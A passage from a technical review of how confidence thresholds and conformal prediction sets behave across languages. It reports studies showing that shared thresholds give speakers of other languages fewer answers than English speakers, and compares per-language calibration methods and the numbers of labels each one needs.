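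Yao and colleagues studied how evenly a single threshold works across languages when it is not fitted to an error target. Before sending any requests, they wrote an analysis plan that fixed the sample, models, threshold, scoring and main measure. They sampled 1,000 MASSIVE items and sent each one, in all 51 languages, to each of three interfaces.

Their main measure is a paired gap. For a language L, they take the items that the model gets right in both English and L, and compute

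d_L = share of the English versions answered − share of the L versions answered.

If the model's answers to 100 items are correct in both languages, and the system gives 80 of them in English and 43 in Javanese, abstaining on the rest, the gap d_L is 37 points. The final figure is the average of d_L over the 50 languages other than English. Because each comparison uses the same items and only correct answers, the gap measures differences in confidence rather than accuracy.

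| | gpt-6-luna | Decision-1 | pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paired gap, in points (95% interval) | 11.2 (9.0 to 13.3) | 11.7 (10.2 to 13.2) | 8.6 (7.2 to 9.9) |
| Answer rate in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Answer rate in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Lowest answer rate | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |
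| Correct answers withheld, English | 22% | 16% | 13% |
| Correct answers withheld, Swahili | 32% | 33% | 24% |

The gap favoured English in all 150 combinations of model and language. It was 2 points for gpt-6-luna in Japanese and Russian, but 39 points for Decision-1 in Tamil. Selective error stayed below 10% everywhere, so the main disadvantage for speakers of other languages was that the system passed more of its correct answers to a person.

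The choice of 0.9 affects the size of the gap but not its direction. On a separate sample of 150 items, gpt-6-luna's answer rate in English exceeded the average for the other languages by 6 points at a threshold of 0.7, 12 points at 0.9 and 15 points at 0.95. A stricter threshold, which a cautious developer might prefer, therefore widens the gap between English and the other languages.

Results tended to be worse for languages with less data. Yao and colleagues used a published scale that groups languages into classes from 1 (few resources) to 5 (many). At a threshold of 0.9, the average difference from English was 17 points for the 12 languages in class 1 and 8 points for the 7 languages in class 5. However, the difference was largest, at 22 points, for the 3 languages in class 2.

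English requests are not always the least likely to fall below a confidence threshold shared across languages. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sends uncertain requests to a larger model instead of a person. They pooled questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and sent on the half with the lowest confidence. The share sent on differed between languages by 3 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. It was lowest for English in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, for Bangla in three and for Urdu in one. The small models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so these results may have little bearing on the commercial interfaces.

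#### Stable calibration and unequal service

Expected calibration error (ECE) would not have revealed the gap for gpt-6-luna. Its ECE was 4.0% in English and between 2.2% and 5.7% across all 51 languages, and no difference from English was statistically clear. For Decision-1, ECE was clearly higher than in English in one language, while the answer rate was clearly lower in 44. For pplx-decider, ECE was clearly higher in six languages and the answer rate clearly lower in 47.

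This is the situation in the earlier hypothetical example, where a well-calibrated model was less confident in Swahili because it was less accurate there. The models were less accurate in most languages than in English. To adjust for this, Yao and colleagues recalculated every answer rate as if 75% of the model's answers were correct. For each language, they kept the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that clear the threshold. The answer rate in English was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher than the average for the other languages.

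This comparison shows that the mix of correct and wrong answers does not explain the whole gap, but the lower confidence may still be justified. For example, a perfectly calibrated model could report 0.95 on 80% of English requests and 40% of Swahili ones, and 0.6 on the rest. After the same adjustment, its answer rate at a threshold of 0.9 would be 73% in English and 40% in Swahili. This 33-point gap arises even though every stated probability is right, because fewer of the model's answers warrant high confidence in Swahili. The measured gaps are therefore good evidence of unequal service but weak evidence that the models' confidence is biased against other languages. Separate thresholds would not be enough to remove the inequality, since English still had a higher answer rate when each language had its own threshold for the same error target.

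Yao and colleagues got different results from a public XLM-RoBERTa model that its developer had fine-tuned on labelled data in every MASSIVE language. Its paired gap was only 1.8 points, and it answered 91% of the English requests. But 13.9% of its answers in Khmer, its worst language, were wrong, and its ECE ranged from 9.4% to 14.0%. A model that is very confident about nearly everything will have a small gap at a threshold of 0.9 in any language, so this result does not show that training on more languages would make the commercial interfaces fairer without increasing their errors.

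#### Native requests and local instructions

Every request in MASSIVE was originally written in English, which could give English an advantage. The translations may be awkward, and the models may have seen the English requests in training because the dataset has been public since 2022. Yao and colleagues therefore used InjongoIntent, in which native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests. Of these requests, 622 have a human translation into English.

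The gap was larger here, at 28.5 points for gpt-6-luna, 33.4 for Decision-1 and 25.0 for pplx-decider. For gpt-6-luna, the answer rate was 41% for the original requests and 75% for their English translations. With machine translations of 640 requests in each of five of the languages, the gaps were 13.3 to 32.1 points. The African-language text is the original, so awkward translation into African languages cannot explain these results. The sizes of these gaps cannot be compared with those on MASSIVE, which has different intents and mostly different languages. A translator may also make a request clearer, which would widen the gap.

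Translating the question and the intent descriptions into the user's language did not help. On 150 items per language, the paired gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points for gpt-6-luna and changed by less than three points for the other two interfaces. Translating the user's request into English nearly closed the gap at 0.9.

### A threshold fitted on a smaller English sample

Yao and colleagues also fitted a threshold for gpt-6-luna to a selective error of 5% on English. On MASSIVE, they fitted it on 83 English requests and tested it on 67 other requests per language. At the threshold of 0.74, the model made no errors on the English test requests it answered, but its selective error exceeded 5% in 12 of the 51 languages, with a maximum of 11% in Albanian.

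A single split of so few requests is a weak test, because three errors among 50 answers would exceed the target. Over 200 random splits, the English threshold missed the target in 69% of cases. Thresholds fitted on each language's own requests missed it in 47%, so the small samples explain much of the failure, but not all. The 69% figure also fits Brom's result better than the single split's count of 12 languages does.

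On XNLI, the English threshold of 0.98 missed the 5% target in all 15 languages, including English. The selective error was 9% in English, 11% in Bulgarian and 29% in Turkish. The English figure comes from 6 errors in 65 answers, which could be bad luck, but no threshold brought gpt-6-luna's observed error down to 5% across all 300 English pairs in the study. Šuppa and Kopčan ran into the same limit when their threshold for this model accepted no English XNLI requests. The guarantee already failed in English because the model's most confident answers were not accurate enough.

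### Too many errors or too few answers

A threshold can fail by letting through too many errors or by allowing too few answers. Which of these happens depends on how many correct and wrong answers clear it. Among the answers a system gives, the ratio of wrong to correct ones is

(wrong answers overall / correct answers overall) × (share of wrong answers above the threshold / share of correct answers above the threshold).

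When accuracy falls, the first factor rises. Selective error then stays the same only if the second factor falls enough to compensate, which requires the model's confidence to fall faster on wrong answers than on correct ones. The rates that Yao and colleagues report for gpt-6-luna at a threshold of 0.9 imply the following:

| Dataset and language | Accuracy | Correct answers above 0.9 | Wrong answers above 0.9 | Selective error |
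|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, English | 78% | 72% | 14% | 5% |
| MASSIVE, Swahili | 66% | 51% | 6% | 6% |
| XNLI, English | 82% | 74% | 43% | 11% |
| XNLI, Swahili | 65% | 62% | 45% | 28% |

On MASSIVE, the share of wrong answers that scored above the threshold was less than half as large in Swahili as in English, which almost offset the lower accuracy in Swahili. The system was still safe to use but less useful. On XNLI, there were nearly twice as many wrong answers in Swahili as in English, and about the same share of them scored above the threshold.

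A developer can see a falling answer rate in the system's logs, but needs labels to detect a rise in errors. Errors can rise even when the answer rate changes little. On XNLI, a small open model called laya-multilingual answered 71% to 83% of requests in every language, but its selective error ranged from 9% in English to 34% in the worst language.

These experiments cannot show whether the type of failure depends on the task or on the translation, because the two datasets differ in both, as Šuppa and Kopčan acknowledge. One possible explanation is the number of options in each task. An unsure model can spread its probability over 59 intents on MASSIVE, so few wrong answers reach 0.9, while XNLI has only three options. The English rows of the table partly support this, because wrong answers were three times as likely to clear the threshold on XNLI without any translation. Those rows do not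 explain why the models' errors increased so much more in other languages on XNLI than on MASSIVE.

Labels changed by translation could explain some of that increase. If translation altered the correct label in 5% of the German pairs and a model judged the German text correctly, about 5% of its confident answers would count as errors. That is similar to the increases of 3.0 to 8.0 points that Šuppa and Kopčan found in German and French, and the relabelling check on French was too small to rule out this explanation. Translation would have to change far more labels to explain the 17-point increase for gpt-6-luna in Swahili, which seems less likely with professional translators.

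The check with native African requests does not settle whether the translated labels cause the errors, because it covers only intents and measures the answer rate on items that the model gets right. A better test would apply the English thresholds to translated XNLI pairs that native speakers have relabeled, or to new pairs that they have written in their own languages. If the errors remained high, the translated labels could not be the cause.

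## Prediction sets calibrated separately for each language

A developer with labelled examples in every language can give each language its own threshold. This restores set coverage in all of them without retraining the model. However, it can send many more requests to a person in languages where the model is weak. It also does not limit the share of the system's answers that are wrong.

### The guarantee within each language

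Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor that has a 5% error rate overall but is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. Mondrian conformal prediction addresses this by sorting examples into categories and comparing each new example only with calibration examples from its own category.

If the categories are languages, the developer runs split conformal prediction once per language. The usual ranking argument then applies to that language's examples alone, so for each language ℓ

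P(the set contains the correct answer, given that the request is in language ℓ) ≥ 1 − α.

Calibration examples and new requests have to be exchangeable only within each language, so, unlike a pooled guarantee, this one still holds when the mix of languages changes. Under the one-label rule, the guarantee for each language also limits the joint error in that language to α. The developer can choose a different α for each language.

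Each language needs its own labeled examples. At α = 0.1, the minimum is nine per language, so a service in 51 languages needs at least 459. The guarantee is an average over all requests in a language, so coverage can still be poor for a particular dialect or topic. A developer could use finer categories, such as Swahili questions about health, but each category would need its own labeled examples.

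Vovk proves that this refinement cannot continue down to single requests. If every exact input has zero probability of recurring, a guarantee for each input requires sets that contain on average at least (1 − α)K of the K possible answers. The earlier argument gave the same minimum for a language without labels. The reason is similar here, since an input that never recurs is also a category without labels.

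Researchers in machine translation used separate thresholds for each language pair before the recent work on abstention. In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva and Martins (2023) studied a model that predicts the quality score a person would give a translation, with an interval around each prediction. They tested 16 language pairs with a target coverage of 90%. With one pooled threshold and intervals from quantile regression, coverage ranged from 79% for Tamil to English to 99% for English to Japanese. It was below the target for all nine pairs that translate into English and above it for the other seven. Separate thresholds brought coverage for every pair to between 88% and 91%.

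### News and tweets in African languages

Vangala and Navya (2026) tested the method for abstention in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*. They did not use a language model because they had in mind organisations with no GPU, little labelled data and people who check uncertain cases. Their classifier weights short character sequences and words by how often they occur and feeds them into a logistic regression. One classifier per task handles all languages and trains in minutes on a single processor core.

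Vangala and Navya used two datasets. MasakhaNEWS contains news articles on seven topics in 16 languages spoken in Africa, including English. AfriSenti contains tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral, with training data in 12 languages. It also has test data in Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages the tweet classifier was not trained on. They split the held-out examples at random 30 times, each time using half for calibration and half for evaluation. The target was 90%, and the system followed the one-label rule.

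The pooled threshold met the target on average, with set coverage of 90.2% on news and 90.1% on tweets. But coverage was 77.5% for Somali news and 83.7% for Tigrinya news, compared with 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin. On tweets, coverage was more than two percentage points below the target in seven of the 12 trained languages. Languages with many calibration examples and confident predictions have the most influence on the pooled threshold.

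With per-language thresholds, coverage was between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language. For Somali news, the pooled system labelled 90.5% of the articles itself, and 79.5% of those labels were right. Its joint error was therefore 0.905 × 0.205, or about 19%, above the 10% limit. With a threshold set for Somali, the system labelled 57.1% of the articles, and 94.4% of those labels were right, so the joint error was about 3%.

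A joint error of 3% is much lower than the promise requires, because misses on abstentions also count towards the 10%. A threshold chosen to limit joint error directly could probably let the model answer more Somali articles and still keep the promise.

The share of requests deferred to a person became very unequal across languages. It rose from 9.5% to 42.9% for Somali news but stayed under 5% for Amharic, Yoruba and chiShona news. On tweets, it was 84.7% for Amharic and 85.1% for Xitsonga, but 34.6% for Igbo. The difference between Amharic news and Amharic tweets shows that deferral depends heavily on the task as well as the language. Deferral was generally higher where the classifier was less accurate, and this relation was especially close on tweets (a rank correlation of −0.97).

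Total deferral changed much less, rising from 6.6% to 10.1% on news and falling from 59.4% to 58.4% on tweets. Per-language thresholds mostly shifted human review between languages on tweets, but on news they also increased the total amount of review.

### Mostly wrong answers within the limit

The results for Oromo show why a developer needs to know which guarantee a method offers. Under the pooled threshold, the system answered 9.3% of Oromo tweets and got 33.8% of those right, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. Out of 1,000 tweets, it would abstain on 907 and answer 93, getting about 62 wrong. The joint error is the share of all 1,000 tweets that it answers wrongly, so it is only about 6%, within the 10% limit, even though about two in three answers are wrong.

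The system stayed within the limit for Oromo by luck, since the calibration data contained no Oromo and the guarantee did not apply. For Tigrinya, the other unseen language, it answered 16.8% of tweets and was right on 37.6% of those. The joint error was about 10.5%, just above the limit. Set coverage missed its target in both languages, at 77.5% in one and 81.2% in the other.

Fitting thresholds on labelled examples in each language restored set coverage to 90%, but the system then deferred 96.8% of Oromo tweets and 95.0% of Tigrinya ones. This makes the system much safer, although the guarantee would still hold if every remaining answer were wrong. The system answers only 32 of 1,000 Oromo tweets, so its joint error, the share of all tweets that it answers wrongly, cannot exceed 3.2%.

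Vangala and Navya formally define their guarantee as a limit on joint error, but elsewhere they describe it as a limit on selective error. Their method guarantees only the limit on joint error.

### The number and source of the labels

Per-language calibration reaches the right coverage on average even with very few labels. Vangala and Navya measured average coverage of 90.4% with 20 examples per language, and between 89.7% and 90.3% with 50 or more. But coverage varies more when samples are small, a drawback of splitting the calibration data that *Beyond Procedure* (2026) also notes. The standard deviation between splits was about 6 percentage points with 20 examples, 3 with 100 and 2 with 200, which matches the theoretical Beta distribution of coverage. Small samples also led to more deferral on news, 17.5% with 20 examples compared with 10.9% with the full calibration half.

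Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. That holds for average coverage, but according to the Beta distribution, about 15% of samples of 100 labels give a threshold with true coverage below 87%. In a service with 16 languages, about two would be expected to fall below 87%, and the developer wouldn't know which ones.

A developer can guard against this by setting a higher coverage target. An exact bound by Vovk implies that, to be 90% confident that true coverage is at least 90%, the developer should aim for a little over 93% with 100 labels or a little over 92% with 200. With 20 labels, no finite threshold gives this confidence. A higher target makes the sets larger, which usually increases deferral.

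The labelled examples also have to resemble later requests in ways other than language. When Vangala and Navya calibrated on AfriSenti's official development data and evaluated on its official test data, average coverage fell to 87.9% even with per-language thresholds, with 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% for both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. Random splits of the same tweets gave 90% in all three, so the official development and test data must differ. On MasakhaNEWS, calibrating on the official development data made no difference. A developer who takes calibration examples from a public dataset may miss the coverage target even in the right language, and examples from the service's own traffic are safer.

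### Per-language sets from a language model

Yao and colleagues applied the same method to gpt-6-luna's probabilities for the 150 MASSIVE requests in their smaller sample, again with a target of 90%. They averaged the results over 200 random splits, each with 75 requests per language for calibration. The table shows the results for English and some of the languages with the lowest coverage under the pooled threshold.

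| Language | Set coverage, pooled | One-label sets, pooled | Set coverage, per-language | One-label sets, per-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 53% | 91% | 56% |
| Welsh | 89% | 33% | 93% | 18% |
| Swahili | 87% | 27% | 95% | 7% |
| Javanese | 86% | 22% | 96% | 5% |
| Khmer | 84% | 30% | 94% | 8% |

Under the pooled threshold, coverage was below 90% in 16 of the 51 languages. This threshold has no exact guarantee even for average coverage, because its 3,825 calibration examples are 75 requests, each in 51 languages. A new request is not a translation of any of these 75, so it is not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

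Per-language thresholds brought average coverage to between 91% and 96% in every language. But the gap between English and the lowest language in the share of one-label sets grew from 30 to 51 points. With a fixed threshold of 0.9 on the same requests, the gap was 36 points. On XNLI, it was 25 points with the pooled threshold, 47 with per-language thresholds and 21 with the fixed threshold.

Calibrating a separate threshold for Swahili probably did Swahili speakers more harm than good. The pooled threshold had missed its coverage target, but the system answered 27% of Swahili requests and only 2% of those answers were wrong, or about 0.5% of all Swahili requests. The Swahili threshold removed these errors but cut the answer rate to 7%, and the share of requests where the system withheld a correct answer rose from about 42% to 61%. In Somali news, however, low coverage had come with many wrong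 answers. Low set coverage alone is therefore a poor reason to tighten an abstention rule, and a developer should first check how many wrong answers the system gives.

#### The effect of rounding

The prediction sets widen partly because gpt-6-luna's probabilities are rounded to two decimals. If the correct intent has a probability of only 0.01 in too many of the 75 calibration examples, the threshold has to admit every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. A prediction set then contains a single intent only if the other 58 all round to zero. On one split, 42 of the 51 per-language thresholds were this loose.

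In the opening example, the correct intent had a probability of 0.52 in Swahili, which leaves 0.48 for the others. Probabilities that round to zero are below 0.005, so 58 of them add up to less than 0.29. At least one other intent must therefore stay in the set, and the system abstains. Sets averaged 21.5 intents in the language where they were largest, compared with 3.0 in English.

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with a different nonconformity score, APS, which adds up the probabilities of all options more probable than the correct one, plus a random fraction of the correct option's own probability. With this score, per-language thresholds widened English's lead on MASSIVE only from 30 to 35 points, and Javanese had the lowest share of one-label sets, at 21%. On XNLI, the lead still grew from 27 to 41 points. Rounding alone therefore does not explain the widening, though the amount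 of widening depends heavily on the score.

Wrong answers also remained common on XNLI with the original score. Set coverage was about 90% with per-language thresholds, but 24% of the one-label sets in Urdu were wrong, the highest rate of any language. On MASSIVE, the rate was at most 5% in any language.

### Medical questions in Arabic and English

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-adapted Jais. The 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic questions came from medical exams, and most had four options. Each combination of model and language had its own calibration data. Testing each combination at three coverage targets, with and without temperature scaling, gave 24 settings.

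Average coverage over 100 random splits was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24. This confirms that the method works but not that the sets are useful. The table shows the results for a 90% target with temperature scaling.

| Model and language | Accuracy | Options in the average set | One-label sets | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 56% | 63% | 23% | 25% |
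| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

A procedure that ignores the question would need to include 90% of the options on average, and the Arabic sets from Jais are barely smaller. Under the one-label rule, the system would answer 2 in 1,000 Arabic questions with Jais and 49 in 1,000 with Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's one-label sets were still wrong 22% of the time in Arabic, compared with 13% in English.

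These results cannot show that Arabic itself causes the larger sets, because the two benchmarks are not translations of each other and differ in subjects, level and number of options. Mariya therefore does not attribute the differences to language. The study also did not compare per-language thresholds with a pooled one.

The guarantee also hid large differences between subjects within each language. Coverage for Qwen2.5 was 78% on Arabic surgery questions and 81% on English microbiology questions, but reached 96% in other subjects. Some of this variation is probably noise, since there were only 128 surgery and 74 microbiology questions.

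### Equal coverage and equal set size

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that the conflict between coverage and set size is not specific to one model or dataset. They study the case of unlimited calibration data, where sampling error cannot cause differences between groups.

Their starting point is that coverage errors under a pooled threshold cancel out. Let p_g be the share of requests from group g, and let ε_g be the group's coverage minus the target. If scores have no ties at the threshold, then

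p₁ε₁ + … + p_Kε_K = 0, where K is the number of groups.

In the earlier service, coverage was 93% for 80% of the traffic and 78% for the rest, so the sum is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.

A per-language threshold removes these errors but can make set sizes unequal. Gao and colleagues prove that sizes must differ if a group needs a higher threshold than a reference group and already has larger sets at the reference group's threshold. Raising its threshold to reach the target can only make its sets larger. This condition is plausible for languages, because a model that gives correct answers low probabilities often spreads the rest over many options. It can fail if the model is confidently wrong, because its sets may then be small at the common threshold despite poor coverage.

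They also prove the reverse, that making set sizes equal makes coverage unequal. Suppose English needs an average of 1.2 options per set to reach 90% coverage, Swahili needs 2.0, and a developer sets the thresholds so that both average 1.6. If each additional option per set changes coverage by at least 10 points, this shift of 0.4 options raises English coverage by at least 4 points and lowers Swahili coverage by at least 4, leaving a gap of at least 8 points.

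Gao and colleagues found this pattern in three datasets, although the effects were small. In MultiNLI, an English dataset with the same task as XNLI, they treated ten genres of text as groups. The typical coverage error under a pooled threshold was 1.5 points, far less than the 12.5 points for Somali news. Equalising coverage typically changed the average set size by 0.05 options, and equalising set size changed coverage by about 2 points. They did not compare languages in any of the datasets.

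Average set size is only a rough guide to how often the system abstains. If half of the sets in one language contain one option and half contain three, while every set in another language contains two, the average is two in both languages. But because the system answers only when a set contains one option, it answers half of the requests in the first language and none in the second. The theorems therefore do not prove that equal coverage leads to unequal answer rates, although Yao and colleagues observed this.

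Average set size matters more directly when a person sees the prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran preregistered randomised trials in which people answered difficult classification questions with or without prediction sets. The improvement in accuracy from seeing the sets differed more between groups of questions when the sets had equal coverage across groups than when they came from a pooled threshold. They attribute this to equal coverage requiring larger sets for the harder groups, since larger sets help people less, and they recommend equalising set sizes. The groups were not languages, but the same could happen if a service showed its reviewers large sets for Swahili requests and small ones for English requests.

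### Unequal benefits from abstention

Before the work on prediction sets across languages, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had already shown in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that a single confidence threshold can increase differences in accuracy between groups. They used five datasets of images and text in which a model can rely on a misleading cue, and grouped the examples by whether that cue was present. In MultiNLI, for example, a sentence with a negation word often, but not always, contradicts the sentence it is paired with.

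On all five datasets, abstention raised average accuracy but helped the worst group less than the others. On MultiNLI, lowering the answer rate from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On CelebA, a dataset of photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell because the model was especially confident in its wrong answers for that group.

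Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in each language follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy of the answers given |
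|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

In this example, abstention helps the most accurate language most, as measured by the gap between the first two rows, which grows from 24 to 27 points. In the last language, where most answers are wrong, abstention makes the answers less accurate.

Abstention sometimes narrows the gap between languages or leaves it unchanged. In the earlier tests of gpt-6-luna on MASSIVE, a threshold of 0.9 reduced the difference in error rates between English and the least accurate language from 18 points to at most 3. On XNLI, the difference between English and Swahili stayed at 17 points.

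The remedy that worked best in Jones and colleagues' experiments was to train models to be about equally accurate in all groups before any abstention. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group. This training requires group labels, which developers of multilingual models usually have because the groups are languages. For languages in which a system defers most requests, Vangala and Navya similarly recommend collecting more training data instead of accepting a higher error rate.

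## Certifying an error rate in each language, and the labels it takes

A system can stay within a limit on joint error while most of its answers are wrong, as happened with the Oromo tweets. A developer who wants to limit selective error in each language has to choose each language's threshold to do that. The simplest way is to collect labelled requests in the language and take the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of the answers on those requests are wrong. Yao and colleagues tried this with 500 labelled MASSIVE requests in each of 51 languages, and checked each threshold on another 500. Over 200 random splits, the selective error on the new requests exceeded 5% in 49% of the checks for gpt-6-luna, 53% for Decision-1 and 51% for pplx-decider.

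### Why a fitted threshold misses about half the time

This rule lowers the threshold as far as the observed error allows, with no margin for sampling error. The true error is therefore usually close to 5%, and a new sample is about as likely to show more than 5% as less. The average error on the new requests was 5.1% to 5.2%. With more labels, the error exceeds 5% by a smaller amount, but not much less often. If the true error is 5%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 3.1 points with 50 answers and 1.3 points with 300.

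With small samples, a rule that tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes will also favour thresholds that passed by luck. With only 83 labels per language, the share of misses rose to between 54% and 62%. Some misses were large. In the smaller study by Yao and colleagues, 83 Norwegian requests gave a threshold of 0.42, and 9 of the system's next 58 answers were wrong.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that a fitted threshold keeps the selective error, averaged over calibration samples, to at most the limit plus a term β. This term is small if removing one calibration example hardly moves the threshold, which is likely when confidence ranks answers well. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% limit, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.6 percentage points, and the error was just above the limit.

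The published bound adds β to the error limit, but this term seems too small. The proof averages a loss over all requests, including those on which the system abstains, so the added term should be β divided by the answer rate. At an answer rate of 27%, a β of 0.6 points becomes 2.2 points. The corrected bound is weaker for languages in which the system answers few requests.

### Testing thresholds before using one

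Learn-then-Test makes a stronger promise, a high-probability bound: with 90% confidence, for example, the true selective error at the chosen threshold is at most 5%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, obtain this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. As Yao and colleagues applied it, the procedure is:

1. Fix a grid of thresholds in advance, here the 50 values from 0.50 to 0.99.
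2. At each threshold t, count the calibration requests that the system would answer, n_t, and the wrong answers among them, e_t.
3. Compute the probability of seeing e_t errors or fewer if the true error rate were 5%, which is P(Bin(n_t, 0.05) ≤ e_t). This is the p-value. A small value is strong evidence that the true rate is below 5%.
4. Certify the thresholds that pass after a correction for the number of tests, and use the lowest of them. If none passes, abstain on every request.

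Suppose we test at the 0.1 level whether the system's error rate is below 5%, and the system answers 100 calibration requests at some threshold. With one error the p-value is 0.037, which passes. With two errors it is 0.118, which fails, even though the observed error rate is only 2%. With 300 answers the test allows nine errors, or 3%.

Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a threshold that is too permissive, and 50 tests give many chances for this to happen. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the 10% by 50, so each p-value has to be at most 0.002. A threshold with even one error in 100 answers then fails.

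Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The developer tests 0.99 first, then 0.98 and so on, each at the full 0.1 level, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The order must not depend on the calibration data.

Both versions assume that the calibration requests and later requests are drawn independently from the same source. Yao and colleagues cite a study of similar interfaces by Messoudi and Mansar, in which simple fitted thresholds exceeded their target in about half of the settings and Learn-then-Test thresholds did so in 7.8%.

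### Limiting joint error on average

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels but promises less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Joint error fits, because a higher threshold can only turn wrong answers into abstentions. If the system answers k of n calibration requests wrongly at a given threshold, the method chooses the lowest threshold for which

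(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The joint error is then at most α on average over calibration samples. With α = 5% and 100 labels, the system may answer up to four calibration requests wrongly. At the same α, the smallest usable sample is 19 labels, including labels for requests on which the system abstains.

The method needs fewer labels because its guarantee is weaker. If the system answers 27% of requests, a joint error of 5% allows a selective error of 18.5%. The method can't simply limit selective error instead, because selective error sometimes rises with the threshold. For example, if one of ten answers is wrong and has the highest confidence, raising the threshold until only that answer remains increases the selective error from 10% to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise with the threshold, its true average can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

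### The smallest sample that can pass

Certifying a threshold takes the fewest labels when the calibration sample contains no errors. If the true selective error were 5%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. For 90% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.1, so n must be at least 45. A Bonferroni correction over 50 thresholds lowers the limit to 0.1/50 = 0.002, which raises the minimum n to 122.

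These numbers are counts of answered requests, so a language with a low answer rate needs more labels. At a threshold of 0.9, gpt-6-luna answered 27% of the Javanese requests. A developer would need about 45/0.27 = 167 Javanese labels to get 45 answers, or 452 to get 122.

Guaranteeing the error rate in all languages at once requires more labels. If a service certifies 51 languages with 90% confidence each, about five of the certificates could be wrong. With independent samples, the chance that all 51 are right could be as low as 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.5%. To be 90% confident in all of them together, the developer can divide the allowed 10% chance of error by 51, which leaves each certificate about a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

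| Promise and method | Error-free answers needed per language | Labels at a 27% answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| One language, fixed sequence | 45 | 167 |
| One language, Bonferroni over 50 thresholds | 122 | 452 |
| All 51 languages, fixed sequence | 122 | 452 |
| All 51 languages, Bonferroni over 50 thresholds | 198 | 734 |

The joint promise therefore multiplies the minimum by less than three, although it covers 51 times as many languages.

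Real samples usually need to be larger than this, because a good threshold still produces some errors. If the true selective error is 2%, a sample of 45 answers has no errors only 40% of the time. With 200 answers, the test allows five errors, and the same threshold passes 79% of the time. At a 27% answer rate, getting 200 answers requires about 740 labels.

### Results with 83 to 500 labels

Yao and colleagues used their 1,000 MASSIVE requests per language to measure how often fixed-sequence testing certifies a threshold with different numbers of labels. The table shows how often it did so across all languages and 200 random splits. In brackets are the answer rate for English and the average answer rate for the other 50 languages, with a failure to certify counted as zero.

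| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Decision-1 | pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% (0%, 0%) | 0.2% (0.6%, 0.1%) | 4% (23%, 2%) |
| 150 | 2% (11%, 0.8%) | 30% (29%, 15%) | 27% (46%, 15%) |
| 300 | 11% (14%, 4%) | 63% (61%, 32%) | 55% (71%, 31%) |
| 500 | 18% (24%, 6%) | 87% (74%, 45%) | 78% (78%, 46%) |

One or two hundred labels are enough to get average set coverage right, but rarely enough to certify an error rate. With 300 labels, certification succeeds more than half the time on two of the three interfaces. These success rates are averages across languages, and individual languages differ widely. With 500 labels, pplx-decider obtained a certificate for English in every split but for Khmer in only 12% of splits.

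For gpt-6-luna, even 500 labels were rarely enough. Its selective error in English was 5.1% at a threshold of 0.9, so only a stricter threshold could pass, and stricter thresholds leave fewer answers to test. Testing starts at a threshold of 0.99 and passing requires at least 45 answers, but in the smaller study no language had more than 26 at that threshold.

The results also depend on where the sequence starts. When Yao and colleagues added a threshold of 1.00 to the top of the grid, Decision-1 and pplx-decider never obtained a certificate. Neither ever returns a probability of exactly 1, so there were no answers to test at the first threshold and the procedure stopped. Bonferroni does not depend on the order, but with 500 labels it produced a certificate in only 23% of cases for Decision-1, 19% for pplx-decider and 0.6% for gpt-6-luna.

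A better starting point might avoid some of these failures. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points if the developer divides the 10% among them. With five, the minimum rises from 45 answers to 77. A developer could also use separate unlabelled requests to choose each language's starting threshold so that enough requests reach it.

#### Unequal answer rates at the same error rate

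Even without certification, a shared error target leaves speakers of other languages with fewer answers. The table shows the results when Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to a 5% selective error, using 500 labelled requests in that language.

| | gpt-6-luna | Decision-1 | pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate, English | 57.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
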